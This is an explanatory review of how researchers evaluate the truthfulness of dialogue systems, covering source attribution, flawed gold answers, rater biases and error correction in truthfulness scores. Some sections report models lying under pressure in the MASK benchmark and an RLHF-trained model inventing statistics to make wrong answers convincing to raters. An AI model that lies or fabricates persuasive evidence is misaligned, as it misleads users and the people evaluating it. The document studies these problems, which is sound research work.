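Rashkin and colleagues asked trained raters to judge each response in two steps. The raters first read the response and the earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether they understood everything in the response. Raters who did then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the response. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters who can see it may use it to make sense of an unclear response.

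To check that the test worked as intended, researchers compared versions of a question-answering model that were given the source document with versions that weren't. Raters found full support for about 87% of the understandable responses from the versions with the document, but for less than 26% from those without it.

Raters can apply the test very strictly to names. One response named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, but the document referred only to "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the response because they couldn't be sure this was the same person.

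Support from a source is also different from truth. A gold response in the same study said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, named the musical but not the year, so the response failed, although 1945 is correct. An accurate report of a false document would pass. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the reliability of the source to a separate evaluation.

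They also leave out relevance. When a user asked what era the British Invasion in music took place in, one model answered with a list of bands. The response passed because the document supported it, although it didn't answer the question.

### True to the system's own action

In their smaller study, Fang and colleagues took the source of truth from inside the system, using actions predicted by an existing dialogue system, MTTOD. An action is a structured description of what the assistant should convey to the user, and MTTOD predicted one for each turn. The conversations came from MultiWOZ, a dataset covering things like hotels, restaurants and trains. Fang and colleagues converted the actions into programs and wrote 14 rules for describing them. Their constrained system then worded the responses, which they compared with MTTOD's own.

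Two of the paper's authors rated the responses for 100 randomly chosen examples and agreed on every rating. They counted a response as truthful if it matched the predicted action. All 100 constrained responses did, compared with 89 from MTTOD.

Seven of MTTOD's 11 failures came from problems with delexicalization, a technique in which a model writes a placeholder such as "[hotel name]" and software later fills in the actual name. In the other four, the model had made something up.

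A response can pass this check even when the action is wrong. Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the north of the city, and MTTOD wrongly predicts that the assistant should report that there are none. Either system could then respond "Sorry, there are no cheap hotels in the north" and pass, because the response matches the action, even though the hotel database lists some.

Checking responses against the predicted actions makes sense in a study of how to word responses. If raters had checked them against the database instead, MTTOD's mistakes in choosing actions would have lowered both systems' scores and made their wording harder to compare. But the constrained system's score of 100 out of 100 shows only that it described the predicted actions accurately, which its rules were designed to ensure. The share of its responses that gave users correct information could be lower.

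The constrained method's higher score on MultiWOZ also doesn't show that it was more accurate there than on the calendar data, where it scored 91.6%. The calendar raters were crowdworkers who had to consult a database, while the MultiWOZ raters knew the research well and could compare each response with a predicted action.

### When the gold response is wrong

Raters can use a gold response as a source of truth only if it is correct, and even then a true response may contain different facts. If a user with two meetings today asks what is on their calendar, a response that names the second meeting is true even if the gold response names only the first.

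Experts had validated the 297 gold responses in the calendar study, yet 23 failed the truthfulness question. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three datasets that had no such validation, in which people had chatted about a topic with a short text in front of them. Two linguists read 200 responses from each dataset and checked whether the text supported them. The table shows the percentage of responses with unsupported content.

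| Dataset | Entirely unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 |

The researchers also had four crowdworkers judge 4,000 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, and the total there was even higher, at 74.4%.

Dziri and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for anything that a reader can't verify from the text, including true statements, opinions and personal experiences, so these figures don't mean that more than 60% of the responses were false. Opinions and personal experiences made up more than half of the hallucinations in every dataset. Rashkin and colleagues reproduce an exchange from Wizard of Wikipedia in which one person asks whether the other has been to Kentucky, and the other replies that their parents are from there. No encyclopedia article could support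 that, but it is a good reply in a conversation. The dataset's makers wanted engaging conversations and let people use the text as they liked.

Such responses become a problem when developers use them as a standard of truth. Rashkin and colleagues found that only 16% of the gold responses they sampled from Wizard of Wikipedia were fully supported, compared with 92% of responses from a model trained to stay close to the source. An evaluation that rewarded similarity to the gold responses could easily penalise this model for leaving out unsupported remarks.

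Models also learn from these examples. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2, an early language model, produced unsupported content in 81% of its responses, compared with 62% of the dataset's gold responses. According to Daheim and colleagues, crowdworkers later repaired part of the dataset to create a new one called FaithDial. In conversations started by the person seeking information, they edited 44% of the training responses that were based on a text, and all such responses in the validation and test sets.

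Gold texts for other tasks vary widely in how fully their sources support them. Rashkin and colleagues found full support for 54% of the understandable reference summaries in a news dataset, 88% of the gold responses in a question-answering dataset and 91% of the reference descriptions in a dataset of tables. The news summaries came from highlights that journalists wrote for readers. In one, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its division, which the article never stated. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers already knew.

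### Newer audits of benchmark answers

Wrong gold answers are also a problem in benchmarks for current language models. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for them using the results of 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. If strong models tend to miss a question that weaker models get right, the stored answer may be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. Land traced some of the errors to older datasets, whose answers benchmark makers had copied without checking. Other items had no single defensible answer.

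Disagreement from models isn't enough to show that a stored answer is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the stored one. An automated checker then examined about 1,000 of these questions and found the stored answer wrong in 238 cases and correct in 653, with most of the rest uncertain. The 24% error rate applies only to the flagged questions, so the rate across the full benchmarks could be much lower.

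The number of errors found also depends on who makes the final decision. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines a test set of paired assistant responses, each labeled with the response people preferred. The researchers flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs and asked language models from three companies to review their labels. One model judged 191 labels wrong. At least two models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Preferences leave more room for disagreement than calendar dates, but an audit of dates would also need a rule for unclear cases.

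Sometimes the best response is to decline to answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of a benchmark of medical calculations. Some of the gold answers used the wrong information from the patient's record, and others combined the right information incorrectly. The benchmark also stored answers to questions that no one could answer as posed. The researchers suggest keeping these questions and changing their gold answers to "N/A", so that a system earns credit for recognising that they can't be answered.

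### True responses and honest systems

Truthfulness scores do not measure honesty, though the two are easily confused. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthful statements, which match the facts, from honest ones, which match the speaker's own beliefs. No system knows everything, so none can be truthful about everything, but even a system with very limited knowledge can be honest by reporting what it believes.

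To measure honesty, researchers therefore need evidence of what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it has no reason to say anything else. They first give the model a task that pressures it to misstate a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. Another language model identifies the answer each response gives. The researchers count a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer, and an inaccuracy if the neutral answer contradicts the facts.

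Ren and colleagues found that honesty and accuracy often diverge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the two orderings were identical). Those models also tended to lie more under pressure, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

More recent results also differ greatly between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its coding model a MASK honesty score of about 45%, similar to most of the others tested, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, scores factuality and honesty separately. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score, but across all the models tested, higher factuality went with slightly higher honesty.

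Researchers also define honesty differently. MASK tests for false statements that contradict a model's beliefs, and it doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a measure that also covers whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that guesses confidently and is usually correct could score well on truthfulness but badly on this measure.

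A false response may just reflect a lack of ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates dishonesty, where a system asserts something contrary to its beliefs, from incompetence, where it fails to form accurate beliefs. The calendar ratings can't show which of these caused an error. When the unconstrained system wrote "May 3rd" instead of "March 3rd", raters could see that the date was wrong, but nobody had tested what the model believed the date was.

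With constrained decoding, a true response is even weaker evidence of the model's beliefs, because the grammar can rule out a wrong month to which the model assigns a higher probability than the correct one.

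## Can raters judge truth separately from wording and relevance?

A rater reads the whole response before answering any question about it, and may already have formed an opinion of it. That general impression is likely to sway their judgements of the response's particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a rater who likes how a response is written may be slower to suspect that a date in it is wrong. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that researchers have largely ignored this effect when they ask people to rate the factual correctness of language models. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found 9 that measured correctness and completeness with scales based on raters' impressions.

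The calendar study's questions are more specific than such scales, but a rater can still let one answer influence another.

### Why easy text feels true

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they take it in, which psychologists call processing fluency. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or hard-to-read yellow ink on a white background. Participants judged the black statements true more often than chance would predict, whether or not they were true, but did not do so for the yellow ones.

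Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and people tend to believe statements more when they have seen them before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for unpublished results, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations on average, a small but reliable effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that earlier studies found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew.

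Ease of reading is sometimes a fair clue to truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But ease of reading is a poor clue in text from a language model, because the model can write a wrong date as smoothly as the right one.

According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the illusory truth effect occurs reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together. Comparisons of dialogue systems can easily create this contrast, because a rater may see a clumsy response from one system right after a polished one from another.

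Psychologists know less about whether ease of processing affects truth judgements specifically. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that familiarity also makes people like things more, and that most studies of the illusory truth effect don't compare truth ratings with other ratings. If ease raises ratings in general, raters would score a polished response higher on relevance as well as truth.

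Truth also takes more work to judge than grammar. A rater can spot a grammar error like "2 event" by reading the sentence, but has to look up a date to check it. In the calendar study, all three raters agreed on grammar for 95% of the gold responses, but on truthfulness for only 80%.

### Correct facts under the wrong request

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters can judge truth separately from qualities such as wording and relevance. They collected 900 summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of these outputs, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error, including bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, refusing a reasonable request, self-contradiction and factual error. A different group gave the outputs overall scores.

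The researchers also showed some outputs under the wrong request to check that raters were attentive. Raters scored the mismatched output lower than the one beside it more than 97% of the time.

These mismatched outputs also show how well raters judge truth separately from relevance. Suppose a rater sees accurate instructions for changing a tyre in response to a question about making gin. The response is irrelevant, but its facts are still correct.

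Raters marked the mismatched outputs down for relevance and not for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request.

The instructions told raters to judge each type of error separately where possible, and to use Wikipedia or Google to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". For example, they told raters to mark a correct but irrelevant response as fine for factuality.

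Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then expect to find errors in a response they consider bad. Raters might also reasonably call a summary's statements false when it appears under the wrong article, because the statements don't match the text on the screen, and this could explain part of the result. It wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions, because a rater needs only the response to find those.

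Raters also agreed less about factuality than about simpler matters such as refusal. The researchers collected five extra sets of ratings for 200 pairs of outputs and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.64 for factuality and 0.94 for refusal.

### Errors in assertive text

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the responses by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative, or to use very simple or very complex language. Five models wrote 1,500 outputs, some without a style instruction for comparison. Because style might also affect how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

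The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group found a factual error. It leaves out outputs that refused the request.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style. The gap was about 22 percentage points for assertive text but only 5 for cautious text. An evaluation based on the crowdworkers' ratings would rank the first three styles in the wrong order, with assertive text as the most accurate and cautious text as the least, the reverse of what the researchers found.

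Crowdworkers found more errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer. Their explanation for the lower error rate they found is that cautious outputs tend to be shorter and so contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so many of the cautious outputs are missing from the comparison.

The researchers' own figures come from small samples. If they divided the 300 outputs evenly among the five styles, the published percentages fit counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, so the true order of the three styles is uncertain. The evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive text is stronger, because they reported errors in about 2% of assertive outputs, while the researchers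 reported errors in about 25%. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Assertive wording also affected ratings of repetition, which raters could judge without looking anything up. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. So the effort of checking facts can't fully explain the effect of assertive wording.

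### Other tests of the same biases

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and are much weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. But more recent studies have found that raters behave similarly.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with only a bare statement of certainty or doubt, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Guessing would give 50%.

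People can also gain confidence without gaining much accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

A response can sound confident without words like "definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants the beginning of an AI system's answer to a difficult geography question and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied heavily on confidently worded answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements,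 which express neither doubt nor certainty. Most calendar responses, including false ones, are plain statements.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots on detailed criteria over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and they relied more on the form of an answer as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

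Other evidence suggests that raters can judge truth separately from wording. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), computer science graduates compared original answers with versions that researchers had rewritten to change their length or emotional tone. On a scale where 3 meant that the two versions were equally good, factual consistency averaged 3.01, within the 0.30 margin that the researchers had set for equivalence. Seeing both versions together may have helped raters notice that the facts were the same.

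Most of the studies with poor results asked people to judge answers they couldn't check or had little reason to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which participants who had neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study. Calendar raters had the database, so their ratings should depend less on how plausible a response sounds.

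### Ungrammatical but true

In the calendar study, responses sampled randomly from the grammar scored 62.3% on grammaticality but 92.3% on truthfulness, the same truthfulness score as the gold responses. This suggests, indirectly, that bad grammar did not make responses seem false to raters.

The failure counts show that raters gave different answers to the two questions. Even if all 23 of the untruthful responses from random sampling were also among its 112 ungrammatical ones, raters still judged the other 89 truthful. They also separated the two in the other direction. Unconstrained decoding produced 53 responses that failed on truthfulness and only 4 that failed on grammar, so raters judged at least 49 responses to be well written and false. (These minimum figures are calculated from the published scores.)

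There could still be a smaller halo effect. Random sampling sometimes produced generic responses, and Fang and colleagues say that leaving out information helped its truthfulness score, which may have hidden a penalty for bad grammar. The errors were also often mild. "I found 2 event on Monday" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, so the error should hardly affect processing fluency.

Fang and colleagues don't report how many responses failed both questions. If raters' answers about grammar and truth were unrelated, about 9 of the 297 randomly sampled responses would fail both. A much higher number could be a sign of a halo effect, but it could also mean that some ungrammatical responses really were misleading.

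Both decoders scored about 99% for grammaticality, so grammar can't explain the difference in truthfulness between them. If smooth writing made raters overlook errors, it would mainly have helped the unconstrained system, which made more errors, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

The small gain in relevance is more doubtful. For some of the unconstrained system's ten extra relevance failures, raters may have seen a wrong date and concluded that the system had also misunderstood the request.

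### Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Raters' biases can also shape the systems they evaluate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer assertive answers, this training can make the model more assertive without making it more accurate.

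Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its overall score. They also compared Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, to Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores by another method. When the two models' outputs received similar quality scores, Llama 2's were more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

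In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on raters directly. Their model received a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and generated an argument for it. The 35 raters could see the story on screen and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They practised on warm-up examples first, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

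RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but raters approved of its answers more often. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The table shows how often raters accepted these wrong answers. In a similar experiment, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

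| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters of the story questions used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they weren't simply making less effort. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree.

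In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that, for about 86–88% of the questions, the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. As a result, the training did little to reward correct answers.

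Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story questions with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the model's rewards no longer rose while its accuracy fell. This suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

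The critics didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They mainly question whether normal RLHF would produce a model like the one Wen and colleagues trained. Even if they are right, raters who had the story in front of them and a financial reason to be careful still accepted most of that model's wrong answers.

The calendar model learned to imitate gold responses and had no training on human approval, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two decoders. It matters more for current assistants trained on people's preferences. A higher truthfulness score after such training could mean that the assistant makes fewer errors or that raters notice fewer of them. Researchers need an independent check of the facts to tell which.

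### Keeping the judgements apart

Clear instructions are the easiest remedy, but they weren't enough in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment. Worked examples may help more than general advice. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which workers first pick out ambiguous cases, and researchers then add some of them to the instructions with the correct ratings. In a calendar study, researchers could include the "May 3rd" response, explain that it fails on truthfulness, and specify whether it also fails on relevance.

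Researchers can also ask different raters different questions, so that answering one doesn't influence the next. Hosking and colleagues found this kind of influence when they compared overall scores from people who had just checked the same outputs for errors with scores from people who hadn't. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors in almost every case, because checking for errors had drawn attention to them. The researchers therefore didn't let anyone do both kinds of rating.

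But a rater with only one question still reads the whole response. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study judged only whether answers were correct, and persuasive arguments still misled them. Giving each rater only one question can stop a judgment about relevance from affecting the judgment about truth, but it can't hide the response's tone. It also takes more time, because three people have to read each response instead of one.

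Showing raters the source helps only if they can find the relevant fact in it. The stories in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read in three minutes. Evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages or a model's explanations. When they reached the wrong conclusion, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

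A calendar is easier to search, especially if the interface shows only the days in question. But the interface shouldn't show only the event that the assistant's program found, because raters would then approve an accurate description of the wrong event.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a response into single facts, so that raters judge less of the style and more of the content. For example, Fang and colleagues report a response that gave the wrong time for an event the next day. A researcher could turn it into a short list:

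- One event tomorrow matches the request.
- Its name is "Fly in".
- It starts at 5:00 PM.
- It ends at 5:30 PM.

A rater who compares each line with the calendar has to look at the start time, which should be 4:00 PM. But someone has to write the list, a mistake in it could hide an error or create a false one, and four checks take longer than one.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. Training probably helps, but the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had both practice and bonuses. More raters can average out individual mistakes, but a majority vote won't remove a bias that most of them share.

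Researchers can measure their raters' bias by adding test items to the evaluation. For example, they can show the response "No, I didn't find any event on March 3rd" under both a related and an unrelated request, with the same calendar. Its truth depends only on the calendar, so if raters call it truthful less often under the unrelated request, relevance is affecting their judgement of truth. To test the effect of grammar, researchers can show some raters "I found 2 events on Monday" and others "I found 2 event on Monday", again with the same calendar. The difference in truthfulness scores would show how much two systems' scores could differ because of wording alone.

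## How much rater error is hidden in a truthfulness score?

In the calendar study, three raters checked each response against the same calendar, but they often disagreed on whether it was true. All three gave the same answer for 71% of the unconstrained system's responses, 76% of the constrained system's and 80% of the gold responses. If every response is either true or false, at least one rater was wrong about each response they disagreed on.

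A majority vote turns raters' disagreements into a single pass or fail, which can still be wrong. A false alarm, where raters mark a truthful response as untruthful, lowers a system's score. A miss, where they mark an untruthful response as truthful, raises it.

### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can be high simply because nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose three raters never open the calendar, and each answers "no incorrect information" at random 90% of the time. All three would give that answer for 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the responses and report an error in another 0.1%, so they would be unanimous on 73% of the responses.

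Researchers therefore use measures that allow for chance. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of raters per response:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the probability that two raters of the same response gave the same answer. Pₑ is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole set match. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

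Fang and colleagues don't report kappa, but their figures limit its possible values. Three raters form three pairs. All three match when the raters are unanimous, and one matches when they split two to one. For the constrained system, P, the share of pairs that match, is therefore 0.76 + 0.24 × ⅓ = 0.84.

Pₑ depends on q, the share of all answers that report incorrect information, and equals q² + (1 − q)². The value of q depends on how the 8.4% of responses that failed came to fail:

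- If all three raters reported an error in every failing response, q is 0.084 + 0.24 × ⅓ = 0.164. Then Pₑ is 0.726 and kappa is 0.42.
- If every failing response failed by two votes to one, q is 0.084 × ⅔ + 0.156 × ⅓ = 0.108. Then Pₑ is 0.807 and kappa is 0.17.

The table applies the same calculation to all four sets of responses.

| System | All three raters agree | Responses that failed | Possible kappa |
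|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the grammar | 71% | 7.7% | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Unconstrained decoding | 71% | 17.8% | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Constrained decoding | 76% | 8.4% | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Gold responses | 80% | 7.7% | 0.21 to 0.46 |

(These ranges are a calculation from the published figures and assume that raters could answer only yes or no. The paper mentions tied votes, which three people can't produce with two options, so the form probably had a third answer and the ranges are approximate.)

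Raters were unanimous equally often for random sampling and unconstrained decoding, but the possible kappas are higher for unconstrained decoding because it made more errors, so chance accounts for less of the agreement. Mei and colleagues got a similar result when they coded research papers for their review. Their coders matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes/no questions, but the two-rater version of kappa was only 0.51.

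Careful raters can still have a low kappa if few of the responses are false. Raters who each catch 80% of false responses and wrongly flag 5% of true ones, independently of each other, would have a kappa of 0.56 if 20% of the responses were false, but only 0.18 if 2% were. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare how carefully people rated two systems with different error rates.

A high kappa doesn't prove that raters were right, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. Someone has to check their ratings to find out how often they were right.

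### The gold responses that failed

Fang and colleagues examined the 23 gold responses that failed on truthfulness. They attributed nine failures to "arguably bad data" and eight to crowdworker mistakes. The other six had tied votes, so they failed without a majority of raters calling them false.

If the nine cases of bad data really were false, the raters were right to reject them. Of the other 288 responses, which were true, raters wrongly failed eight, or 14 counting ties. That would put their false-alarm rate on gold responses between 2.8% and 4.9%. The word "arguably" suggests that some of the nine were matters of opinion, in which case the rate could be higher.

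Because of these failures, a system that made no errors of its own would score only about 92% with the same faulty data and the same raters. The constrained system's 91.6% is so close to this that its 25 failures may include few or no false statements. The 92% figure is an estimate, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

Correcting the other scores by subtracting the gold responses' failure rate of 7.7% would account only for false alarms. It would leave the unconstrained system with untruths in about 10% of its responses. Gold responses contain few errors, so they provide almost no evidence of how many errors raters miss.

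Adding more raters might not raise the ceiling much. If all the constrained responses were true and each rater independently misjudged 8.8% of them, all three raters would agree on 76% of the responses, as they did in the study. But two raters would rarely misjudge the same response, so only six or seven of the 297 would fail. In the study, 25 failed. Raters gave adverse answers to the same responses far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Faulty calendar records or ambiguous requests may be the cause, and extra raters wouldn't remove failures of that kind.

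### A second check of 100 responses

Fang and colleagues also compared each system's responses with the gold responses on 100 random examples and sorted the differences into categories. They found 19 cases of "untruth", their category for incorrect information, from the unconstrained system and none from the constrained one. They judged another seven unconstrained and eight constrained responses acceptable even though they differed from the gold response, because the gold response itself contained a factual or language error.

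For the unconstrained system, the researchers' figure of 19% is very close to the crowdworkers' failure rate of 17.8%, as the paper notes. This looks like good evidence that the crowdworkers were accurate.

The constrained system's figures don't fit that explanation. Crowdworkers flagged 8.4% of its responses as untruthful, while the researchers found no untruths. If crowdworkers wrongly flagged the unconstrained system's true responses at the same rate and caught every false one, they would have flagged about 26% of its responses. They flagged far fewer, so they must have missed some untruths.

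### Correcting for false alarms and misses

The share of responses that raters mark as untruthful is the sum of the untruths they catch and the true responses they wrongly flag:

observed rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the researchers' counts as the true rates, it gives both of the unknown error rates for the raters' majority vote. (The paper doesn't make this correction; what follows is a calculation from its figures.)

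For the constrained system, the true rate is 0%, so every failure is a false alarm and the false-alarm rate is 8.4%.

For the unconstrained system, 19% of the responses are untrue and 81% are true. Raters wrongly flag 8.4% of the true ones, which accounts for 6.8 percentage points of the 17.8% of responses they flagged as untrue. The remaining 11 points must be untrue responses that raters caught, so they caught about 58% of the untrue responses (11 of 19 points) and missed about 42%.

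If 19% of the 297 responses were actually untruthful, there were about 56 untruthful responses. The raters would have caught about 33 of them and wrongly flagged about 20 truthful responses, which adds up to the 53 failures in the published score. The total would be almost right because the false alarms nearly offset the 23 or so misses, but more than a third of the responses counted as failures would be truthful.

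The errors don't cancel in the same way when someone compares the two systems. Subtracting one system's equation from the other's gives

observed gap = true gap × (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The measured difference in truthfulness would be 19 × (1 − 0.42 − 0.084), or about 9.4 points, which is about half of the real 19-point difference.

With these raters, a system whose responses were all true would score 91.6%. A system whose responses were all false would still score 42%, because the raters would miss that share of its errors. The score can therefore vary by only about 50 points across the full range of truthfulness.

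This also makes evaluations more expensive, since a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many requests to detect.

### How uncertain is the correction?

The 58% figure depends heavily on the 19 untruths found in an inspection of only 100 examples. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a percentage, gives a plausible range of 12.5% to 27.8% for the true rate of untruths. Raters would have caught 84% of the untruths if the true rate were at the low end of that range, but only 42% if it were at the high end.

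Even this range is calculated as if the other numbers were exact. A constrained system with a true untruth rate of about 3% could still produce no untruths in 100 responses. If that were the real rate and the unconstrained system's were still 19%, the true gap would be 16 points and raters would have caught about 66% of the untruths. Applying the correction to the gold responses gives an impossible true error rate of −1.4%. The false-alarm rate is based on the constrained responses, and the gold responses failed slightly less often, so a difference of only two failures is enough to make the estimate negative.

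The correction also assumes that raters made mistakes at the same rate for both systems. This is plausible because both systems wrote short, plain statements in a similar style, so a bias towards assertive wording should affect them about equally. But if raters wrongly flagged only 5% of the unconstrained system's true responses, instead of 8.4%, they would have caught 73% of its untruths.

Another assumption is that the researchers' judgements were correct. The people who inspected the responses belonged to the team that built the constrained system, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which system wrote which response. They also looked only at differences from the gold responses, so they wouldn't have counted an untruth if a system repeated a false gold response word for word.

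Shared errors of this kind matter little. About 3% of the gold responses arguably had bad data. If both systems repeated errors at that rate, their true rates would be 3% and 22% instead of 0% and 19%. The true gap would still be 19 points, and the share of untruths caught would be 57%.

The gap in truthfulness is therefore probably larger than 9.4 points, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it is closer to 12 or 20. A better estimate requires measuring the raters' mistakes directly.

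### Planted errors

Researchers can insert errors into some of the responses and count how many the raters find. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can measure the miss rate without a second set of ratings.

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, planted 355 errors in 40 human-written, newspaper-style reports of basketball games. They expected the reports to contain few mistakes already and wanted to keep the raters from becoming complacent. A simple procedure chose sentences at random and put at most one error in each, by replacing a player with a teammate, changing a number by up to about 30%, or swapping a word for its opposite, such as "win" for "loss".

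Three raters checked each report, and 94% of the planted errors were caught by at least two of them. The raters also found 63 errors that the original writers had made, or about 1.6 per report. One writer had swapped two digits and given a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34.

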